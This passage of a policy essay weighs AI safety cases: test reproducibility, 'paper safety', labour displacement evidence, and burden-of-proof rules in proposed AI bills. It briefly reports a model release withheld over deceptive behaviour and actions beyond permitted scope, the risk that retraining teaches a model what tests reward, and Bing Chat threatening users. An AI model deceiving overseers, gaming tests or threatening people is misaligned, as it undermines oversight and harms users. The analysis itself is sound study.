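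The press accounts don't include the model's failure rates or the rate OpenAI would have accepted. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the model missed the standard by a little or a lot, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently. The standard also involves a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A test that measured only task completion would have rated GPT-6.1 as an improvement.

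According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the deception and train the same base model again, with rewards for the right behaviour. If the next version passes the same tests, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned what those tests reward. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need tests that played no part in the training.

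### Whether anyone else can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. If a developer announces that its model refuses 94 per cent of harmful requests, another team would need the requests, the rules for judging a refusal and the exact version of the model to repeat the test. Developers often withhold the requests. When a developer says that outside red-teamers could not get dangerous help with weapons from its model, it almost never publishes the red-teamers' procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

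Companies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, because publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would normally publish everything another team needs. If publishing the material would be dangerous, they would show it to reviewers in confidence. If they could not share it with reviewers either, they could describe the result but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

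A conference can't impose this rule on a system card, which a company publishes itself, but a regulator could apply it to a safety case. The rule is good because it limits what a developer may conclude from secret evidence without forcing it to publish anything. But even a reproducible result may show little. If another team had repeated Anthropic's survey with the same answer options, it might have got the same result and would have learned just as little about how small the risk was.

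### "Paper safety"

Critics have long worried that people who write safety cases look only for evidence that the system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

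Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes how a safety case can fail. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. He thought many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

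Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Staff who must argue that a model is safe may find it harder to judge whether it is.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case, since a good one brings together evidence from throughout development. They praise the rigour of AI researchers' testing and don't accuse the researchers of wanting rubber stamps, but they think the work could end up producing them if it neglects risk management. They also criticise a published template in which test results directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to explain why the results justify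 the claim. Buhl and colleagues add that writing an argument out in full helps to stress-test it. METR's reviews support this, since METR could object to particular steps only because Anthropic had written them down.

The reply is right about what a safety case should be, but Leveson and Greenblatt describe what people produce under pressure. The Nimrod's safety case came from an experienced company and a ministry that knew the method well. AI developers' record so far is mixed. Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers were inconvenient, but it also raised its estimate of misalignment risk when the evidence got worse, and OpenAI gave up a release.

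Outside reviewers can correct for some of this bias if they see the contrary evidence and can publish what they find. METR saw confidential material about the February survey, and Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review. But under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information.

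## Whether labour displacement belongs in a safety case

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does work that people did. It can happen when a model works exactly as its developer and buyers intended, whereas developers test for sabotage and help with weapons because they don't want their models to do either. The American laws on frontier AI and most company policies leave labour displacement out. Some researchers think this is a mistake, though it isn't always clear whether they want more research, better protection for workers or a new duty on developers.

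### The argument for making work a safety issue

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, make the fullest argument for treating job loss as a safety issue. They don't set it out formally, but it depends on these claims:

1. AI safety is about making AI systems beneficial, as well as preventing misuse and catastrophe.
2. Generative AI is already taking work from people, and companies are moving from tools that assist workers to tools that replace them.
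3. Automation is outpacing society's ability to adapt, and the gains go mostly to owners and highly skilled workers.
4. Safety researchers pay relatively little attention to this.
5. AI safety should therefore prioritise the future of work.

The claim about AI safety's purpose is a matter of definition, and someone who thinks the field should deal only with catastrophes will reject it. For the claim that AI is taking work, Hazra and colleagues cite research on freelance platforms, where listings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and listings for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after the arrival of image generators. Freelance work is easy to cancel, so AI may affect it much faster than it affects ordinary employment.

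The claim about adaptation is the most disputed. Hazra and colleagues report the opposing view, that earlier waves of automation created new industries and that machines often raise demand for the workers who use them, but they don't really answer it. They respond to people who would limit AI safety to catastrophic risks by arguing that a society can also reach catastrophe gradually, as inequality and economic disruption build up, and that people's judgements about distant disasters are often biased. This supports what they call an "additional need" to study work, but not the priority they call for in their title.

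The argument gives safety researchers good reason to study labour, and some already do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, has a section on employment, which cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

It also gives some support to the conclusion that governments should protect workers. Hazra and colleagues recommend better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for people whose work goes into training data. A government could adopt all of these policies without calling job loss a safety problem. Whether it should adopt them depends on how many people AI displaces.

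But the argument doesn't show that a developer's safety case must cover displacement. Hazra and colleagues never mention safety cases, and they assign most of the work to governments, universities and unions. The closest they come is writing that an AI researcher must be aware of job losses and "address safeguards", but they don't name any safeguards. They also doubt that slowing AI down would work, because development would continue elsewhere. That doubt also applies to safety cases, since requiring one that a developer can fail is a way of slowing AI down.

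### Young workers in exposed jobs

The size of the problem is uncertain too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records from the company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how susceptible the occupations' tasks are to language models.

From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

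This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have since found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain and the United States.

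Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that their results are descriptive and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused. They also tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and allowing for further differences between them:

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
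| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Amount of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The final figure is not statistically significant. By the usual formula, its 95 per cent interval runs from exposed jobs being about 19 points behind to about 3 points ahead, so the data are compatible with both the full gap and no gap.

Controlling for degrees may also remove part of AI's own effect. AI could be hurting graduates because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, controlling for degrees corrects an error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range.

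The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample, but about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a national government survey.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that language models can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If a study measures only exposure to AI, the effect it finds may therefore be partly due to remote work.

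Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they examined exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a large increase in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

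Lambert and Schindler suggest that juniors working remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes them a worse investment. They also found that employers who had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards. This is better evidence than a ranking of occupations because it relies on what employers did, not what they could have done. Their results do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, since they concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

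Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified jobs by seniority, while their own study used payrolls and classified workers by age. Nobody seems to have settled which approach gives the better test.

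Other researchers favour the remote work explanation. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of exposure to AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed, part of America's central bank, reached a similar conclusion about graduate unemployment. It also quotes the Harvard economist David Deming as saying that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

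Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the decline began early, and explain that exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, lost roughly all of that gain by November 2022, and then lost another 17 points. A return to normal wouldn't explain that later loss. AI could, but so could the lasting effects of remote work.

### Graduate unemployment and other countries

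If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at a monthly US government survey for June, July and August 2026. New graduates look for jobs in these months, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

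The rate did not spike in 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two points higher but still showed no significant increase. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, and they too call their analysis descriptive.

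This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. The number of young people working in exposed occupations can therefore fall without their unemployment rising. As with the trial of laboratory novices, the lack of a significant rise doesn't prove that there was none.

Results from other countries also differ. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute in Germany found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8 per cent. Eurofound, an EU agency, found that hiring had slowed by similar proportions for younger and older people across the EU's 27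 countries. It ranked occupations by workers' actual use of AI tools rather than their potential use.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms reporting heavy use of AI did not employ significantly fewer people in total than other firms. Bertheau (2026) reports in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed jobs and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed.

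The pattern in Canada is nearly the opposite. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI is more likely to replace workers. The rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, when employers may have overhired.

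There is fairly good evidence that fewer young people are entering some occupations exposed to AI in several countries, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason. These studies all look at AI as a whole, and none estimates how many jobs one company's model has eliminated.

### A claim about a whole occupation

Suppose a regulator tells the developer of the chat model to include jobs in its safety case anyway. The developer would need a claim that somebody could check, such as:

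> Releasing model M will not cut employment in occupation O by more than X per cent within T years.

Suppose a developer claims that its chat model will not cut customer service employment by more than 15 per cent within three years. The developer would first have to say what counts as a cut, because if it chose the measure afterwards, it could almost always find one that met the limit. For example, employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by 11 per cent, which would be within the limit. Compared with employment among young people in other jobs, it is down by 19 per cent, which would break the limit. After allowing for other explanations, the gap is about 8 points, which would be within the limit again.

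Even with an agreed measure, the developer would have to work out how much of the fall its own model caused. Economists have struggled to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, even though remote work spread years earlier. It would be much harder to separate the effects of two similar chat models that went on sale to the same employers in the same month. The developer would also probably have replaced the model before the three years were up.

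When rivals sell similar models, a developer can easily defend the claim that its own release makes almost no difference to job losses, but the claim is nearly useless. Suppose call centres will cut a fifth of their staff whichever of five similar models they buy. If one developer withheld its model, the call centres would buy another and cut about as many jobs. All five developers could therefore make the claim truthfully, even though a fifth of the staff would lose their jobs.

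Labour displacement also depends on how employers use the model. If the model lets each call-centre agent handle 25 per cent more calls, an employer with the same number of calls needs 20 per cent fewer agents. If shorter waiting times attract 25 per cent more calls, the employer needs as many agents as before. The developer could try to forecast this, but it does not control the employer's prices, customers or plans.

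Unlike a fatal overdose, displacement usually brings gains to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that, after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. If the developer can subtract new jobs from lost ones, programmers' gains will hide translators' losses, but if it can't, almost every labour-saving machine would fail the same test.

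Labour displacement has no agreed limit comparable to the nuclear industry's limits on the risk of death. Governments have long accepted that occupations shrink because of trade, fashion or better tools. A limit would probably have to depend on speed, since an occupation can lose 15 per cent of its workers mostly through retirement over ten years, but not over six months.

Finally, a developer that expected to exceed the limit could do little about it short of withholding the model. Its classifiers can recognise a request for help with nerve gas, but a request to answer a customer's complaint looks the same whether the company has kept its staff or dismissed them. The developer could raise its prices or refuse to sell agents that work without supervision, but many customers would go to a competitor.

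The claim fails mostly because no single developer has enough control over employment in a whole occupation, which is a common problem with systemic harms. Job loss is not too vague to assess, since jobs and pay are much easier to count than distress, and losing them does serious harm.

### A claim about one employer

A claim about one workplace avoids many of these problems. Suppose an insurance company wants to use the chat model in its ten call centres, which employ 400 people. The company might promise not to dismiss anyone because of the model. But if 80 people leave in a normal year and the company replaces none of them, it will have 320 staff a year later without having dismissed anyone. The American and French findings suggest that employers adjust roughly this way, by hiring less.

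A better claim would be that in the first year the company will employ at least 380 people in these centres and hire at least 30 without previous experience. If 80 people leave, it has to hire 60 to stay at 380. Anyone with access to the payroll can check both figures. The company can meet both targets because it decides how fast to introduce the model and whether to retrain staff for other work. It could also agree on the figures with a union, which would settle the limit for this workplace even though society has no general one.

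The claim sets a minimum number of staff regardless of why jobs are lost, so nobody has to prove that the model caused the losses. The company would reasonably want an exception for a collapse in its business, which it should define in advance, for example as a 10 per cent fall in calls. If it also wanted to know the model's effect, it could introduce the model in five randomly chosen centres first and compare them with the other five. Ten centres might be enough to detect a large effect, but not a small one.

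This claim is partly a prediction and partly a promise, because the insurer can make it come true. Safety cases often depend on promises, such as a rule that a plant will shut down above a certain temperature, so this doesn't disqualify the claim. A more serious limitation is that it covers only the insurer's own staff. If the model helps the insurer take customers from its rivals, the rivals' call centres may shrink instead.

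Here too, the duty holder is the employer, not the developer. But the developer can supply evidence the employer lacks, such as which tasks the model completes without help and how often people have to correct it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts queries to Claude by occupation and by whether they automate a task or help someone with it. A developer could publish similar figures for each new model, though they would show how people use the model, not how many have lost work because of it.

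### Why developers might still have to answer for jobs

People who want the developer's safety case to cover displacement can fairly argue that developers have not been excused from assessing loss of control just because it is difficult. Job loss is much more likely than the catastrophes that companies have tried to write safety cases for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (cited in Fairlie and Wu). A developer that believes this about its own products seems to owe the public some account of it.

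The usual reply is that such forecasts have been poor so far. Fairlie and Wu also note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected more displacement by now than has occurred. This record is a reason to doubt the predicted timing, but it hardly shows that the losses won't come. The evidence up to 2026 is mostly about tools that answer questions and write text, so it may not be a good guide to agents that can do a whole job.

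Developers also intend much of the automation. A customer that replaces its support staff with the chat model may be doing what the developer's sales team suggested, whereas the developer can at least say that it tried to prevent criminal misuse. ISO/IEC ask designers to allow for foreseeable misuse, so it would be odd to ignore the foreseeable results of intended use.

This is the best argument for inclusion, but it justifies less than it first seems to. A company that sells a labour-saving product intends its customers to need less labour for a task, but it doesn't necessarily intend anyone to be unemployed. Societies don't normally make sellers prove that nobody will lose work. A developer does have a reason to tell employers and governments what it can foresee, early enough for them to prepare, but it would be unreasonable to expect it to guarantee the result.

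The argument that might persuade people who care only about catastrophes concerns political power. Hazra and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025) for the idea that replacing human labour with AI could weaken people's control over society, both directly, through their votes and their choices as consumers, and indirectly, through their part in making institutions work. One way this could happen is as follows:

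1. AI does most of the work that people are now paid for.
2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies more than on taxes from workers.
3. Strikes and resignations lose most of their force, because nobody needs the strikers.
4. Governments and companies then have less reason to do what most people want.

If this happened everywhere and nobody could reverse it, it would be as serious as many outcomes that people call loss of control, and it could happen even if every system did what its owner asked.

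The evidence covers only the beginning of this path. A 19 per cent gap for one age group, in a sample where total employment grew, is very far from AI doing most paid work. The later steps are also open to doubt, because pensioners can't strike, but they vote, and many governments take good care of them. A proponent could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. Nobody knows what would happen to voting rights if hardly anyone worked.

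This argument is a good reason to study the link between work and political power, and to watch for early signs such as a falling share of national income going to wages, but the chat model's developer can use little of it in a safety case. One release would move society at most a small distance along the path, and the developer could truthfully say that its rivals would have moved it there anyway, so a limit would have to apply to the whole industry.

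The developer should still name labour displacement in the safety case and say who else could deal with it, as with any harm the case does not cover. The developer can also say which jobs it expects the model to affect, and how soon.

### Other ways to protect workers

Governments and employers have other instruments that are better suited to displacement than a developer's safety case.

| Instrument | Who acts | How it helps | Main weakness |
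|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce impact assessment | The employer | Identifies the affected jobs and consults staff before AI arrives | The employer can complete it and change nothing |
| Reporting duty | Employers, perhaps also developers | Gives governments earlier and better figures | Employers may blame AI for other cuts, or hide its part in them |
| Wage insurance | The government or an insurer | Pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job | Does nothing for people whom nobody hired |
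| Limits on AI-only dismissal | The employer | Makes a person responsible for each dismissal | A manager can approve a thousand dismissals in an afternoon |

Reporting duties are weak when they rely on companies to say why they cut jobs. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks companies have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A reporting duty would work better if it covered the number of entry-level hires as well as redundancies, because a government can count hires without having to establish a company's motives.

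Wage insurance is easy to run because it needs no proof that AI was responsible. Suppose a worker loses a £30,000 job and finds another at £22,000. A scheme that covers half the difference would pay £4,000 a year for a limited time. But a 22-year-old who has never had a job has no wage to insure. Limits on dismissal also leave out people looking for a first job, and might make employers more reluctant to hire them. If the payroll evidence is right about who is losing out, subsidies for first jobs or paid training would reach more of them.

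Amodei prefers to keep jobs separate from model testing. According to Financial Express, he called in a June 2026 essay for mandatory outside tests for the four dangers in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*. He asked governments to measure AI's effects on jobs better and to consider wage insurance, incentives for employers to keep staff, training and, if necessary, long-term income support.

Keeping job losses out of safety cases is sensible, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack but not whether it will cause a call centre to close. It also suits developers, who can keep selling their models while governments deal with the job losses. The safety proposals have more force than the labour proposals, since a model that fails a biology test could stay off the market, but no figure for job losses would oblige anyone to act. A legislature could fix this without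 using safety cases and without anyone having to prove which model was to blame. It could decide now that if entry-level hiring in exposed occupations falls by a set amount relative to other jobs, extra income support and hiring subsidies will start automatically, funded by a levy on AI companies.

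## Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Questions of proof are harder to avoid when a decision concerns one model that could cause harm soon after its release. A legislature, by contrast, can help displaced workers without anyone proving which model caused them to lose their jobs.

### Two default rules

Under a safety case regime, a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. An oil company, for example, can't start up a platform and wait for the regulator to find a fault. Most software reaches the market under the opposite rule, which lets a developer release a system unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

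Suppose the chat model can do some of the steps in an attack on a hospital but not others, and experts disagree about whether a criminal could fill the gaps. With the same test results, the model stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the critics have it. If the results were clear, both rules would lead to the same decision.

The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, matters as much as the burden. In most civil trials, the claimant has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require much stronger evidence, because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If an AI developer only had to show that its model was probably safe, it could release one with a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

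### How likely the harm has to be

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard. Let C be the cost of restricting a safe model, L the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Assume for simplicity that the right decision costs nothing. Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Releasing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is pL. Restricting is better when:

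pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 99, a regulator should restrict the model when the chance of serious harm is above 1 per cent. If C and L are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the evidence puts the chance at 5 per cent and L is 99, releasing the model has an expected loss of 4.95 and restricting it 0.95, so the regulator should restrict it. If C and L are both 1, releasing it has an expected loss of 0.05 and restricting it 0.95, so the regulator should allow it.

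The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, similarly defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill doesn't set a percentage, and under its formula no single percentage seems likely to suit every model.

L should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, withholding this one might prevent only a tenth of the harm. L then falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

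People will also disagree about the value of p in the formula. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and reviewers' estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A developer with the burden of proof would have to justify lowering the higher estimates, while a regulator with the burden would have to justify raising the lower ones. The formula therefore determines the standard of proof but not who should have the burden. One reason to give it to the developer is that the developer has the model, the test results and the staff who know where the problems are.

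### How the scope changes the standard

L is the cost of the harms that the safety case covers, so changing the scope also changes the standard of proof. Suppose withholding the chat model for a year would cost its users £100 million. If the case covers only wrong doses, and a bad model would cause £100 million of harm through them, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the case also covers an attack on hospitals that would cost £9.9 billion, the threshold for that attack is 1 per cent.

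A safety case may therefore need much stronger assurance about one hazard than about another. On its own, a 20 per cent chance that the dosing errors are that bad would not justify withholding the model, but a 2 per cent chance of the hospital attack would. The developer must still fix the dosing errors, since a fix costs far less than a year off the market.

People who want to restrict a model because of its effect on jobs would usually need firmer evidence than people who fear a catastrophe. Governments can compensate people for lost wages, and much of what society would lose by restricting the model is the benefit of saving that same labour.

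### The demand to demonstrate a catastrophe first

Lawmakers sometimes refuse to act on warnings about catastrophic AI until somebody demonstrates the danger. California's SB 1047 faced this demand. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), it was the first American bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier AI, and it would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

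If "demonstrate" means showing that a catastrophe is more likely than not, the threshold is 50 per cent, which the formula gives only when C equals L. The demand then implies that delaying a safe model is as bad as releasing one that kills thousands of people. If "demonstrate" means 95 per cent certainty, C has to be 19 times L. Few people who make the demand would accept that comparison. They probably have in mind ordinary scientific standards, which researchers designed for deciding what to believe rather than what to risk.

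At a threshold of 1 per cent, the advocates still need evidence that the chance of catastrophe is more than 1 per cent and not, say, 0.01 per cent. They can get it from near misses and from tests of single steps in a scenario, without waiting for a disaster. A frightening scenario with no evidence for its steps doesn't meet even this low standard.

Defenders of the demand have two better arguments. First, C may be large, especially for a law that slows every frontier developer for years and delays medical research, among other things. Second, the threshold falls towards zero if advocates can make L as large as they like. Requiring a credible causal path deals with this second problem without raising the standard to 50 per cent. Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake by demanding that a developer prove there is no risk at all, which in effect sets C at zero.

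### The debate over evidence-based policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and a government that waits may be unprepared. This description is fair, but it can make the two mistakes sound equally bad, which they are only if C and L are about the same. A government also has options between acting and waiting. It can make companies collect evidence now, and it can decide in advance which results would lead to a restriction.

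Casper and colleagues go further and argue that requiring too much evidence makes that evidence harder to get. If lawmakers won't require disclosure until they have proof of harm, companies can withhold the proof. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers learned less than they could have.

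According to the paper, the available evidence is also biased, because researchers study what they can measure and get much of their funding from the companies that regulation would affect. A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those flights. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with process rules, which require companies to assess and document risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more.

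They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. By 1965, when a cancer doctor told Congress to wait for better evidence about tobacco, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies were denying existing evidence, whereas many claims about future AI still lack evidence. Industries have also been right that some fears were exaggerated, and a list of the times they were wrong can't show how often they are wrong. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the comparison, because disclosure is a small burden and helps whoever turns out to be right.

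One of the paper's targets is a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones too vague and point out that five of its authors had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. But policymakers can consistently require strong evidence for highly committal policies and weaker evidence for reporting rules. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and a partly different group said that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They favoured more testing before release, more transparency from companies and better protection for outside researchers.

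The two sides now agree on much of what a government should do first. The best objection to the *Science* article is that it gives less help with what to do before better evidence arrives. Suppose a new reporting law will produce good data on cyberattacks in two years, but a developer wants to release a much more capable model next month. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow the release, and waiting for better evidence effectively leaves that decision to the developer.

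Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put less effort into deciding which models to restrict. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they say estimates of the risk from human-level AI aren't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues for resilience over precaution. A resilient society can limit the damage from an attack and recover, whichever model the attacker used. For example, hospitals could keep offline copies of their records, and laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that strict limits on who may have powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile.

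One advantage of resilience is that a hospital's backups work against every attacker, including one who uses a model that no regulator can reach. In the formula, resilience lowers L, the loss from releasing a dangerous model. If better backups cut L from 99 to 9 and C stays at 1, the threshold for restricting the model rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

But the backups have to exist before the attack, and governments often fund such measures only after a disaster. Some losses, such as the release of an engineered virus, may also be too large or too fast to recover from. Someone who refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide. If C is 1 and L is 99, anyone who approves a release is acting as if the chance of serious harm were below 1 per cent, whether or not they think the number is meaningful.

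### Where recent proposals put the burden

Laws that require only disclosure leave the release decision with the developer. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to persuade the state that its assessment of catastrophic risk is right. Anthropic supported the bill because it made disclosure "mandatory, not optional", so a company couldn't gain an advantage by disclosing less. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, would have barred releases that posed certain risks. Disclosure laws are most useful when another body can act on the information, because that body would otherwise have to extract it from the company.

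Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block AI models but would require it to prove the danger. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and no other agency could suspend a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes a lower standard from the company's June proposal, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

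In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects to three other features of the draft. The judge would not defer to the department's findings. The department would have to explain why no alternative to blocking the model would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, but the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If Calvin reads the draft correctly, the judge would weigh C separately but consider L only as part of the finding of imminent risk.

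Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He wants judges to act as quickly as they do in workplace emergencies, and he accepts that the standard can't be so high that nobody uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

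The US House bill comes closer to that. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A provisional order would have to state only a preliminary basis, while a final order would need a written finding with supporting facts. Every order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary could issue an order even if a less drastic correction was available.

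Both bills use the word "imminent", so they differ mainly in what happens while the two sides argue. The formula gives some support to a fast order. Suppose that restricting a safe model for a year would do 12 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one would do 108, which makes the threshold 10 per cent. Suspending a safe model for a month would do only 1 unit of harm. If the danger is imminent, the suspension might prevent the same 108 units, so the threshold for ordering it would be 1/109, or just under 1 per cent. A government could reasonably suspend a model for a month on evidence that wouldn't justify keeping it off the market for a year.

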